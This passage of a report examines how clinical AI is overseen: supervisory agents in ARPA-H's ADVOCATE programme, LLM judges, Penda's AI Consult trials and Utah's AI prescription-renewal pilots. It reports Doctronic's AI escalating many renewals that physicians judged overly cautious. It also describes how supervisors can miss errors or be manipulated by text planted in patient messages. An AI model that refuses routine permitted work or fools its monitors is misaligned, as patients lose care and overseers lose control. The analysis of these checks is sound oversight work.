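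European screening already paid for a second reader, so AI could both improve detection and save labour. Most clinical decisions, however, have only one decision-maker. Adding an AI as an independent second reader there creates disagreements that somebody must settle, and only better decisions can justify that extra work. The Korean results suggest that decisions can improve in this way with mammograms. For scans, slides and photographs in general, a hospital could find out fairly cheaply by running the AI on stored cases and counting the disagreements before it hires anyone to settle them.

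## Programs that check other programs

Arbitration suits mammograms partly because each woman needs only one decision every two or three years, whereas an agent that manages a chronic disease makes decisions all day. Suppose an agent looks after 5,000 people with heart failure and takes two actions a day for each, such as answering a question, adjusting a dose or moving an appointment. If a clinician needs one minute to check each of these 10,000 actions, the checking takes 167 hours a day. That would occupy 21 clinicians on eight-hour shifts, and a clinic that could spare that many would have little need for the agent.

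Approval also causes delay. A patient with heart failure who writes at two in the morning about sudden weight gain, which can mean that fluid is building up, has to wait until somebody is free to approve the answer.

### What a supervisory agent does

A supervisory agent is a second AI system that reads the patient's message and the clinical agent's proposed response. It rates the potential harm of acting or doing nothing, the urgency of the patient's condition, the accuracy of the proposal, and the uncertainty of the reasoning behind it. The supervisor then allows the action or sends it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor can stop that agent altogether.

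Suppose a woman with heart failure reports that she has gained two kilograms in three days, and the clinical agent proposes a higher dose of her diuretic, a drug that removes fluid. The supervisor might approve this if the dose is within the usual range and her latest kidney test was normal. If she also mentions that she can't breathe lying down, the supervisor should send the case to a nurse or doctor at once. If the clinical agent has proposed double the usual dose for dozens of patients since last night's software update, the supervisor should shut the agent off.

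Many of the confidence thresholds described earlier depend on a model's assessment of its own answer, but a separate supervisor can stop an answer that the clinical agent rated with high confidence. It also reads every output, so it could detect a pattern that no clinician would see while approving cases one at a time.

### ADVOCATE

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding an attempt to build such a pair. Its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) invited teams to develop a clinical agent that can change heart patients' prescriptions by itself, and a supervisory agent to monitor it. ARPA-H says the supervisory agent is meant to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve a model's outputs before they affect care. That means moving from A2 to A3 or beyond on Liu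 and Liu's scale.

ADVOCATE has so far produced targets and plans, not results. ARPA-H issued the call for proposals in January 2026 and has since amended it, and ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* gives the target population as people with heart failure. The original call set these targets for the first two years:

| Target | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical agent: serious errors | Under 5% | Under 3% |
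| Clinical agent: appropriate triage | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Supervisor: judging the clinical agent's accuracy | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Supervisor: judging how uncertain an inference is | Over 85% | Over 95% |
| Supervisor: judging urgency and the risk of acting | Over 90% | Over 97% |
| Supervisor: response time | Under 3 seconds | Under 1 second |

Suppose both agents just reach the second-year targets, and the supervisor correctly classifies 95% of the wrong outputs and 95% of the correct ones. Of 10,000 outputs, 300 are seriously wrong. The supervisor stops 285 of them and lets 15 through. It also stops 485 of the 9,700 correct outputs. Clinicians therefore review 770 cases instead of 10,000, and more than a third of the 770 contain a serious error. With the first-year targets, 75 serious errors get through and clinicians review 1,850 cases.

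That would be an impressive system, but a much worse one could also meet the accuracy target. If the clinical agent is wrong in 3% of cases, a supervisor that approves everything is right 97% of the time. ARPA-H sets a separate target for recognising good treatment recommendations, but no explicit target for the share of bad ones the supervisor catches. Evaluators will need to report that share separately, or test the supervisor on cases with far more errors than ordinary care.

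The estimate of 15 missed errors also assumes that the test cases include the errors both agents tend to miss. If 30% of the clinical agent's errors in real care were shared errors, as in the earlier formula, and the tests had left them out, about 100 errors would go undetected.

ARPA-H tries to limit shared errors by requiring the two agents to be developed separately. It calls independent training essential to prevent overfitting and "AI sycophancy", and a team that wanted to build both agents had to submit two technically independent proposals. Both agents will still learn from the same health systems' records and clinician feedback. The call also excludes building a foundation model (the large general-purpose model underneath) from scratch, so both agents could run on the same one.

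### Stanford's supervisor and the planned tests

ARPA-H chose Stanford University to build the supervisor, in three stages that use progressively more computing:

1. A filter looks for outliers, meaning cases or outputs unlike the usual ones.
2. Fixed rules screen the output. A rule might, for example, block a higher dose of spironolactone, a heart failure drug that raises potassium, when the patient's potassium is already high.
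3. An auditing agent researches the output in depth and gives reasons for its verdict on each claim, which a person can inspect.

The order makes economic sense, because auditing every output in depth would be expensive for an agent that produces thousands a day. But an error that looks ordinary and breaks no rule might never reach the third stage, depending on how Stanford decides what to pass on. One example would be a wrong diagnosis with a normal dose of the usual drug.

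Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, are building competing clinical agents. In Updoc's design, every action must pass a built-in set of rules written by clinicians before the software carries it out. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a $62.7 million programme.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory is the outside evaluator. Under the original schedule, the first evaluation starts in month nine and uses simulated patients. The second, in month 21, compares the clinical agents with cardiologists. ARPA-H can drop teams after each evaluation, but that threat is less credible for Stanford, the only team building a supervisor.

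Health systems would then spend 15 months on randomised studies comparing patients who have the clinical agent with patients who receive usual care. They plan to count hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and other serious events. Duke University will coordinate testing across five health systems and rural sites. Kaiser Permanente plans to deploy the agents across 21 medical centres and to run them in shadow mode.

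These studies could show whether patients do better with the whole arrangement, but not how much the supervisor contributes, because a good result might come from a clinical agent that rarely needed stopping. A third group, whose clinicians approve every output, would show what patients gain or lose when the supervisor replaces their approval.

Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs the programme, expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the clinical agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. In the same article, John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, objects that autonomous heart care without clear physician oversight "raises serious concerns about patient safety". In its call for ADVOCATE, ARPA-H expects health systems to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations, but it also told applicants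 that it prefers more automation in both agents.

### How well models judge other models

Evidence on automated checking comes mostly from benchmarks and stored text. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) tested a system modeled on a hospital's hierarchy, in which software routes cases among several tiers of language-model agents according to their complexity. The system did better than single agents and conventional oversight methods on five healthcare safety benchmarks. The lower tiers were crucial for safety, perhaps because the higher ones can't correct a case that never reaches them. With feedback from doctors, the system's performance on triage scenarios rose from 40% to 60%, and its correct assessments didn't get worse.

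A simpler arrangement uses one language model to judge another's output. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found 49 studies that did this with medical text. On structured tasks, such as checking whether a note is complete, agreement between models and experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. On complex reasoning, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.71.

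The lower figures don't necessarily mean that the models judged badly. In one study, a panel of models agreed with clinicians at 0.47, while the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43. When experts differ this much, agreement with them is a poor measure of whether a judge is right. This is a problem for a supervising program, because decisions about diagnosis and treatment are the ones it most needs to judge well.

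The studies also left out several tests that a supervisor would need to pass:

- Thirteen of the 49 used no human experts to validate the judge, and the median among the rest was three experts.
- Only two tested whether a judge favours its own or related models' output.
- None examined whether the judge had the patient's history and other context, or used them properly.

The last omission matters most because a judge given only a discharge summary can rate it complete and well written even if it contradicts the patient's medication list. Only one of the 49 systems had reached routine use.

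### When the judge and the model share a family

GPT models were the only judges in 27 of the 49 studies. If a GPT model also wrote the text, the two models probably learned from much the same material and may have the same gaps in knowledge, which Li and colleagues call shared ignorance. High agreement between them can then be mistaken for evidence of quality.

Nobody in the review measured how often this happens in clinical work. Li and colleagues cite research on more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often than others.

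They use this figure to estimate what a panel of judges could achieve. If each judge is wrong 15% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong about 6% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.6, the vote is wrong 11.4% of the time, so the clinic pays for three judges and removes only about a quarter of the errors. (A correlation isn't the same thing as a 60% rate of identical wrong answers, so this is an illustration and not a measurement.)

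Li and colleagues propose a framework, MedJUDGE, that would allow an error rate of at most 5% where a judge's output directly affects care. Even the independent panel would narrowly exceed that limit. Li and colleagues recommend judges from a different model family than the system under review and, for riskier uses, a panel from several families. A hospital would start with two families, measure how strongly their errors correlate on its own cases, and add families until adding more barely reduces the correlation.

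Earlier systems don't always follow that recommendation. In g-AMIE, the guardrail agent runs on the same Gemini model as the agent it checks. Sharing a model may be acceptable for spotting medical advice, where the rule is fairly clear, but it would be riskier for spotting a missed diagnosis.

### AI Consult: software that checks clinicians

The best clinical evidence on automated checking comes from software that reviews people's decisions. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Since early 2025, a program called AI Consult has used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check some of these officers' work during patient visits.

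Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. When the officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns one of three colours, on average in under three seconds:

- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and the officer can choose whether to read them.
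- Red means a possible safety problem. A pop-up appears, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer makes the final decision, even after a red alert. As with the safety net in German breast screening, the officer commits to a judgement before the software gives feedback on it.

Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave feedback only on request, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. When the new version checked the record only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, officers had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Too many red alerts about incomplete histories made officers likely to ignore them, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts.

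In the first study, Penda randomly gave half the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran in the background without showing its alerts, so Penda could see which ones they would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers could see the alerts, graded a random sample of 5,666 visits.

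Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other officers' patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

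Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade visits. Its grades showed reductions of 19% in diagnostic errors and 22% in treatment errors, both larger than the reductions the physicians found. GPT-4.1 may have detected improvements that the physicians missed. But another GPT model had influenced the care, so GPT-4.1 may also have graded officers more favorably for following advice that it would have given too.

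In the first month, officers with AI Consult left almost as many red alerts unresolved as officers who never saw the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to coach the officers using AI Consult and showed each officer how their rate compared with their peers'. Unresolved alerts fell substantially. The share of visits that triggered a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers were learning to avoid the problems that triggered them. Researchers suspected the opposite effect, a loss of skill, in the Polish colonoscopy study.

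### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether AI Consult helped patients get better. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

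| Result | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This result is consistent with anything from a sizeable improvement to a slight worsening. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the raw count was slightly higher with the software. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

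The quality of decisions did improve. Experts graded 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it. The model cost about four cents per patient. One officer told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

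The check lost some of its value in the trial because officers often did not follow its advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. But the officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6%. Unlike the first study, the trial gave officers no extra incentives to act on alerts.

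A supervisor that can block an action wouldn't lose corrections in this way, but it would also enforce its bad advice, which the officers at Penda were free to reject. The experts reviewed only red alerts, so their ratings don't show how many errors received a green tick, which is the number that matters most for a supervisory agent.

### Who checks the checker?

An automated supervisor is another AI system that can fail, so it seems to need a supervisor too. Adding more models isn't a good answer. In Li and colleagues' example, three AI judges in a row each check a different aspect of a discharge summary. Each is wrong 15% of the time, so at least one makes a mistake in 39% of summaries.

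Supervisors also have weaknesses. Li and colleagues cite attacks on general-purpose judges in which specially written text manipulated the verdict more than 90% of the time, and they found no equivalent tests in clinical settings. A supervisor that reads patients' messages and uploaded documents will also read any manipulative text they contain.

Using a supervisor from a different model family, trained on different material, should reduce the gaps in knowledge it shares with the model it checks, but this doesn't help when the patient's record is wrong. To catch such errors, the supervisor needs another source of information about the patient. For example, if the record omits a drug that another doctor prescribed, a supervisor with access to the pharmacy's dispensing history can catch a dangerous combination that a more capable model reading only the record would miss.

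Fixed rules are another partial answer. A rule that blocks a drug above a certain dose will block it however persuasive the explanation is, and engineers can test the rule thoroughly before anyone relies on it. In the year after Penda introduced simple decision trees for common conditions, alongside other improvements, adherence to guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90%. But the trees covered few of the situations that officers met, so Penda turned to a language model. Rules seem best suited to setting the limits that an agent must never cross, with a model judging everything within them.

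Neither reply shows how often the supervisor is wrong in practice. To measure that, clinicians have to judge a sample of the outputs it let through, preferably without seeing its ratings. This takes far less work than approving every output, but the fewer errors the supervisor lets through, the larger the sample has to be. In the ADVOCATE example, 15 serious errors remain among 9,230 outputs that went ahead. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 60% of the time, and even 3,000 would contain only about five. Clinicians would also be prone to miss errors that turn up only once in about 600 cases. A hospital could sample dose changes and other risky actions more heavily, as long as it also keeps a random sample of the rest, where an error that nobody expected is most likely to go unnoticed.

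## Reducing review in stages as evidence accumulates

Someone has to decide when the evidence justifies moving from approving every output to checking a sample. Utah wrote that decision into its contract with Doctronic, an AI company that renews prescriptions in the state. The contract has three phases, in which physicians first approve every renewal, then review every renewal after it is issued, and finally check only a small share.

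Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office does this mainly to find out whether the rule should change. In Doctronic's case, the enforcing agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which promised not to take action against the AI's renewals as unlawful conduct.

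### How a renewal works

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Its list of permitted drugs has 192 entries, including vitamins, acetaminophen, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances, such as opioids. The system may only renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. Each renewal is for 30, 60 or 90 days, and the system may not change the dose.

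A renewal goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
3. The system asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
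4. It either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

The system also automatically escalates a case when it exceeds preset complexity limits, when the information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians. A language model also evaluates every conversation.

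Most of these layers rely on the same two sources, the patient's answers and the dispensing record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record could add: test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, and notes showing that a doctor has stopped the drug. If a specialist stopped a drug last month and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI, the judge and the reviewing physician can all make the same mistake and approve the renewal.

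The memorandum treats the drug list as somewhat reassuring because, it says, the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list seems to contradict this. It includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by blood tests, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The memorandum also proposes blood tests for patients taking four other drugs on the list.

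### The three phases

| Phase in the signed agreement | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review |

The system moves from A2 to A3 on Liu and Liu's scale in the second phase, when a renewal can reach the patient before any physician has seen it.

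Published accounts differ on whether the 250 are patients or renewals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes review for the first 250 patients, which matches the signed agreement's count of 250 patients in total. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which matches a later version of the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state changed the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

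The new rule is much better because, under the old one, the first 250 patients might mostly have taken statins and blood pressure tablets, and their results would have provided almost no evidence about blood thinners. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, the whole list now needs 2,250 reviewed renewals before it leaves phase one.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. The state lists later changes, but these affect when a group of medications enters phase two, not how many decisions physicians review in it. Ten per cent is the upper end of the range for phase three, so the article's figure may belong to that phase.

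Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Its first term ran until October 2026, and continuing it requires a new decision by the state.

The agreement lists the measures Doctronic must report in phase one, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold for any of them, and neither change fixes this. The only number the system has to reach is a count of cases. The state says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving on, which leaves officials to decide what counts as consistent.

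### The first report

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. The first or second physician found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

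The table converts these percentages into counts for every 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician approved | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the AI in 848 of 1,000 cases, or about 85%. This is lower than the 97%, but most of the difference comes from overly cautious escalations, which take up the patient's time without making care less safe.

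The 97% is higher than the 91% partly because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could add approvals but not remove them. Suppose two physicians each approve 91% of renewals and question the rest independently and at random. At least one of them will approve about 99% of renewals, and both will approve about 83%. Neither figure is better evidence about the AI than the original 91%. If the state had counted only renewals that both physicians approved, the result could not have been higher than 91%.

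If approval by either physician counts as approval, an objection counts only when both physicians object. In the earlier table of decision rules, requiring two reviewers to agree before overturning the AI cut the illustrative catch rate from 60% to 36%. A second opinion is still useful because some of the first physicians' requests may have been unnecessary. But the first physician often objected that the AI hadn't gathered enough information, while the second judged whether the renewal was appropriate given the information it had gathered.

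The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which chooses them and gains if the system moves to the next phase. A physician may hesitate to hold up an employer's product, though this doesn't show that the reviewers were biased, and they did question 9% of the recommendations. The agreement doesn't require reviewers to reach their own decision before they see the AI's, so automation bias could also have raised how often they agreed with the AI.

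The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That agreement would be reassuring if the reviewers were independent and usually right, but among physicians at one company it could also reflect shared habits.

According to the same slides, the state has begun an independent evaluation and wants a third party to validate the reported data. An outside team had already deliberately attacked the system and found potential weaknesses, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. The office judged that existing safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements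 with physicians as no more than minor to moderate in risk. The most useful independent check would be to have outside physicians review a random sample of cases, including ones Doctronic's physicians approved, without seeing the AI's decision.

The overly cautious escalations make it tempting to loosen the AI's threshold for approving renewals. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If tuning eliminated all the overly cautious escalations and no others, the share of renewals recommended would rise from 72% to about 81%. But a looser threshold would probably also let through some of the 193 cases that physicians thought the AI was right to escalate. The state seems in no hurry to reduce escalations, since its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

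### What 250 clean cases could show

If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals of blood thinners, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. An error that happens once in 1,000 renewals has a 78% chance of not appearing in those 250. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error in phase two would lower that upper limit to 0.24%.

Phase one also can't show what happens to patients without a physician's check, because a physician corrects the mistakes first. Phase two can show this, but it exposes patients to some risk. If a physician finds a mistaken statin renewal three days later, they can phone the patient, probably before any harm is done. But three days may be too long for someone who is taking a blood thinner and about to have surgery.

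The memorandum therefore proposes different amounts of review for different drugs. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the system would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each renewal. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the office proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at day 90.

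This seems more sensible than one schedule for the whole list, because the checks continue no matter how well the AI performs in its first few hundred cases. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache medicines.

In phase three, the agreement sets the sample as a percentage, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases. If a medication group has 300 renewals a month, physicians will check only 15 to 30 of them. A month with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate as high as about 18% with the smaller sample and 10% with the larger. A minimum number of reviewed cases for each group would prevent samples this small.

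### The dispute over the pilot

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The signers objected that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the drug still works. Without that review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

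The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce noted that a physician was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also criticized the board for not agreeing its letter in a public meeting. The reply responds well to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but weakly to the board's larger worry. It defends the pilot by citing physician approval of every renewal, which later phases remove.

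The two sides have since set up a joint working group, which now reviews new proposals. Other groups remained concerned. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that designs like this one make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

That describes phase three accurately, but peer review of doctors is also episodic, and most renewals a doctor signs probably aren't reviewed by another doctor. The objection is stronger against this sample because it may be small and the company's own physicians would review it.

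TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* summarises Mello's criticism as limited testing before launch, unresolved questions of accountability, and a need for independent evaluation and public reporting. The main study in Doctronic's application supports the point about limited testing. It compared the company's AI with clinicians in 500 urgent care consultations and found that their treatment plans matched in 99.2%. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-standing prescription is still safe. The company's founders also co-wrote the study.

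The main argument for the pilot is that it would improve access to care. According to the memorandum, an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets in the meantime may go without. The memorandum also cites estimates that failing to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100 billion to $300 billion.

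Those totals are a poor guide to what this system could save. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a share that includes patients who can't afford the drug. At three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. The system also can't save much physician time as long as a physician has to approve every renewal.

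The memorandum's better argument is based on how renewals work now. A covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and most states, including Utah, let pharmacists give an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. Many patients probably don't get the careful reassessment that the board's letter describes. But the memorandum concedes that the comparison has limits, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person, and because missing records matter most in the long-term conditions that Doctronic handles.

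The office considered requiring access to a patient's full record but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video consultation, and note the reason if they refuse. Whether that is safe enough depends on how often ordinary renewals go wrong, and the memorandum acknowledges that national data on how closely clinicians review them are limited. The state could measure that rate by having the same outside physicians audit a sample of ordinary renewals alongside the AI's. Without that comparison, the state has to guess how the AI compares with ordinary practice, and the board is holding it to an ideal standard.

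### Pilots with pass marks

Utah has approved more pilots, some with stricter conditions. In one, Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions. In October 2026 the state added three more: another renewal service, a pelvic floor therapy program, and an acne service that issues initial prescriptions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

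Nolla Health's acne service goes furthest because its AI diagnoses patients and starts treatment. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service costs from $4.99 a month. The state has kept the medical risk low. The AI may prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and fixed rules block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

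| Pilot | What reduces physician review | What restores or tightens it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 filled prescriptions in a medication group, with the state's approval | The state can change or end the agreement, but no event automatically restores full review |
| Legion | Over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, then 99% on the next 1,000 | Audits after incidents |
| Nolla | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases, with two physicians approving each prescription | A severe adverse event pauses the AI and brings back review of every case |

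Nolla's conditions are the best designed of the three. Missed hard stops are cases that the rules should have blocked, so counting them measures definite failures rather than differences of opinion. The company must report a severe event within 24 hours, and full review resumes without a committee having to decide that something has gone wrong. Even in the final stage, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month and every reported disagreement.

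Doctronic's 91% and even its 97% would fail Legion's first test, which requires agreement above 98%. The higher threshold doesn't by itself make Legion's test safer. A fifth disagreement in 250 cases would keep Legion from moving to the next stage, so if the company's own clinicians do the reviewing, they have a strong reason to record agreement in doubtful cases. Physicians also disagree with each other fairly often, as Doctronic's second reviews showed, so agreement above 98% might mean that reviewers are deferring to the AI.

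Planting known errors among the cases would help distinguish the two explanations. A reviewer who agrees with 99% of the AI's decisions but catches most of the planted errors is probably checking properly, while one who also accepts the planted errors is not.

Outside evaluators could do this work. The October agreements include contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). For the acne and pelvic floor pilots, the state says that academic health organisations and auditing firms review decision logs with patients' identities removed and try to break the safeguards. Evaluators can use the logs to find a rule that failed to trigger, but to find a drug that the patient forgot to mention, they would also need to contact some patients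 or obtain their records.

### Licensing AI as states license clinicians

The pilots are temporary, and Utah is considering what might replace them. The state's slides list four possible models, including licensing. Bressman and colleagues have proposed licensing AI much as states license clinicians, and the American Medical Association wants agentic AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. Utah has published only outlines of the four models, so parts of the table are inferences from how each model's human or research equivalent works.

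| Model | What would widen the AI's scope | What would narrow or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice with a physician | The physician's experience of the system's work | The physician's loss of confidence in it |
| Licensing | Training that the FDA has evaluated, then a "digital residency" under state monitoring | Enforcement by the Division of Professional Licensing |
| Clinical trials | Good results in structured, monitored trials | Harm, or no benefit, in a trial |
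| Lifecycle management | Continued good performance after launch | Adverse outcomes, bias, or a decline in accuracy |

The digital residency is close to what the pilots already do. But the attending physician who supervises a human resident usually has no financial stake in the resident's promotion, whereas Doctronic's reviewers work for the company that built the system. Licensing would improve on the pilots if the state, or a teaching hospital without a stake in the product, chose the supervisors.

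An initial evaluation by the FDA would also provide evidence about the task itself, which the Utah pilots had little of when they started. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A state that adopted this model would depend on the FDA for the initial evaluation.

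A medical licence is also much broader than anything in the pilots. An AI licence would have to cover only particular tasks, as a surgeon's list of privileges does, such as renewing certain drugs for adults with stable conditions. Success with acne creams would then not be evidence that the same company's AI should prescribe blood thinners. Collaborative practice is more flexible because a physician can widen the scope one task at a time. But it depends on one person's impressions, and a physician who sees a few hundred cases can't detect rare errors any better than a phase one review can.

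Trials provide the strongest evidence of the four because they measure what happens to patients. But they are slow, and serious harm from a routine renewal may be too rare for them to detect, as treatment failures were in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. Monitoring after launch can cover far more cases, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether the AI caused a bad outcome. A state could reasonably require a trial before the AI starts treatments by itself, then use monitoring to decide how long it may continue.

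The process for ending a licence would need the most change. A medical board usually investigates a complaint against a doctor, hears the doctor's side and then decides on a penalty. This can take months, during which faulty software could repeat the same error in thousands of renewals. Nolla's automatic return to full review, followed by an investigation, is a better model.

Any licence would also have to specify the software version it covers. Under its agreement, Doctronic is expected to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and update its safety settings regularly, but the count of 250 doesn't restart after an update. If Doctronic tuned the system to escalate less after 200 renewals in a medication group, the group could leave phase one after physicians had reviewed only 50 of the new version's decisions. By the rule of three, 50 cases without an error would be consistent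 with an error rate as high as about 6%. Requiring a new count after every small change would discourage useful repairs, so a workable rule might require testing each update on stored cases first and restarting the count only if the update changes more than a few of the AI's decisions.

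## Measuring whether the checks work, before and after deployment

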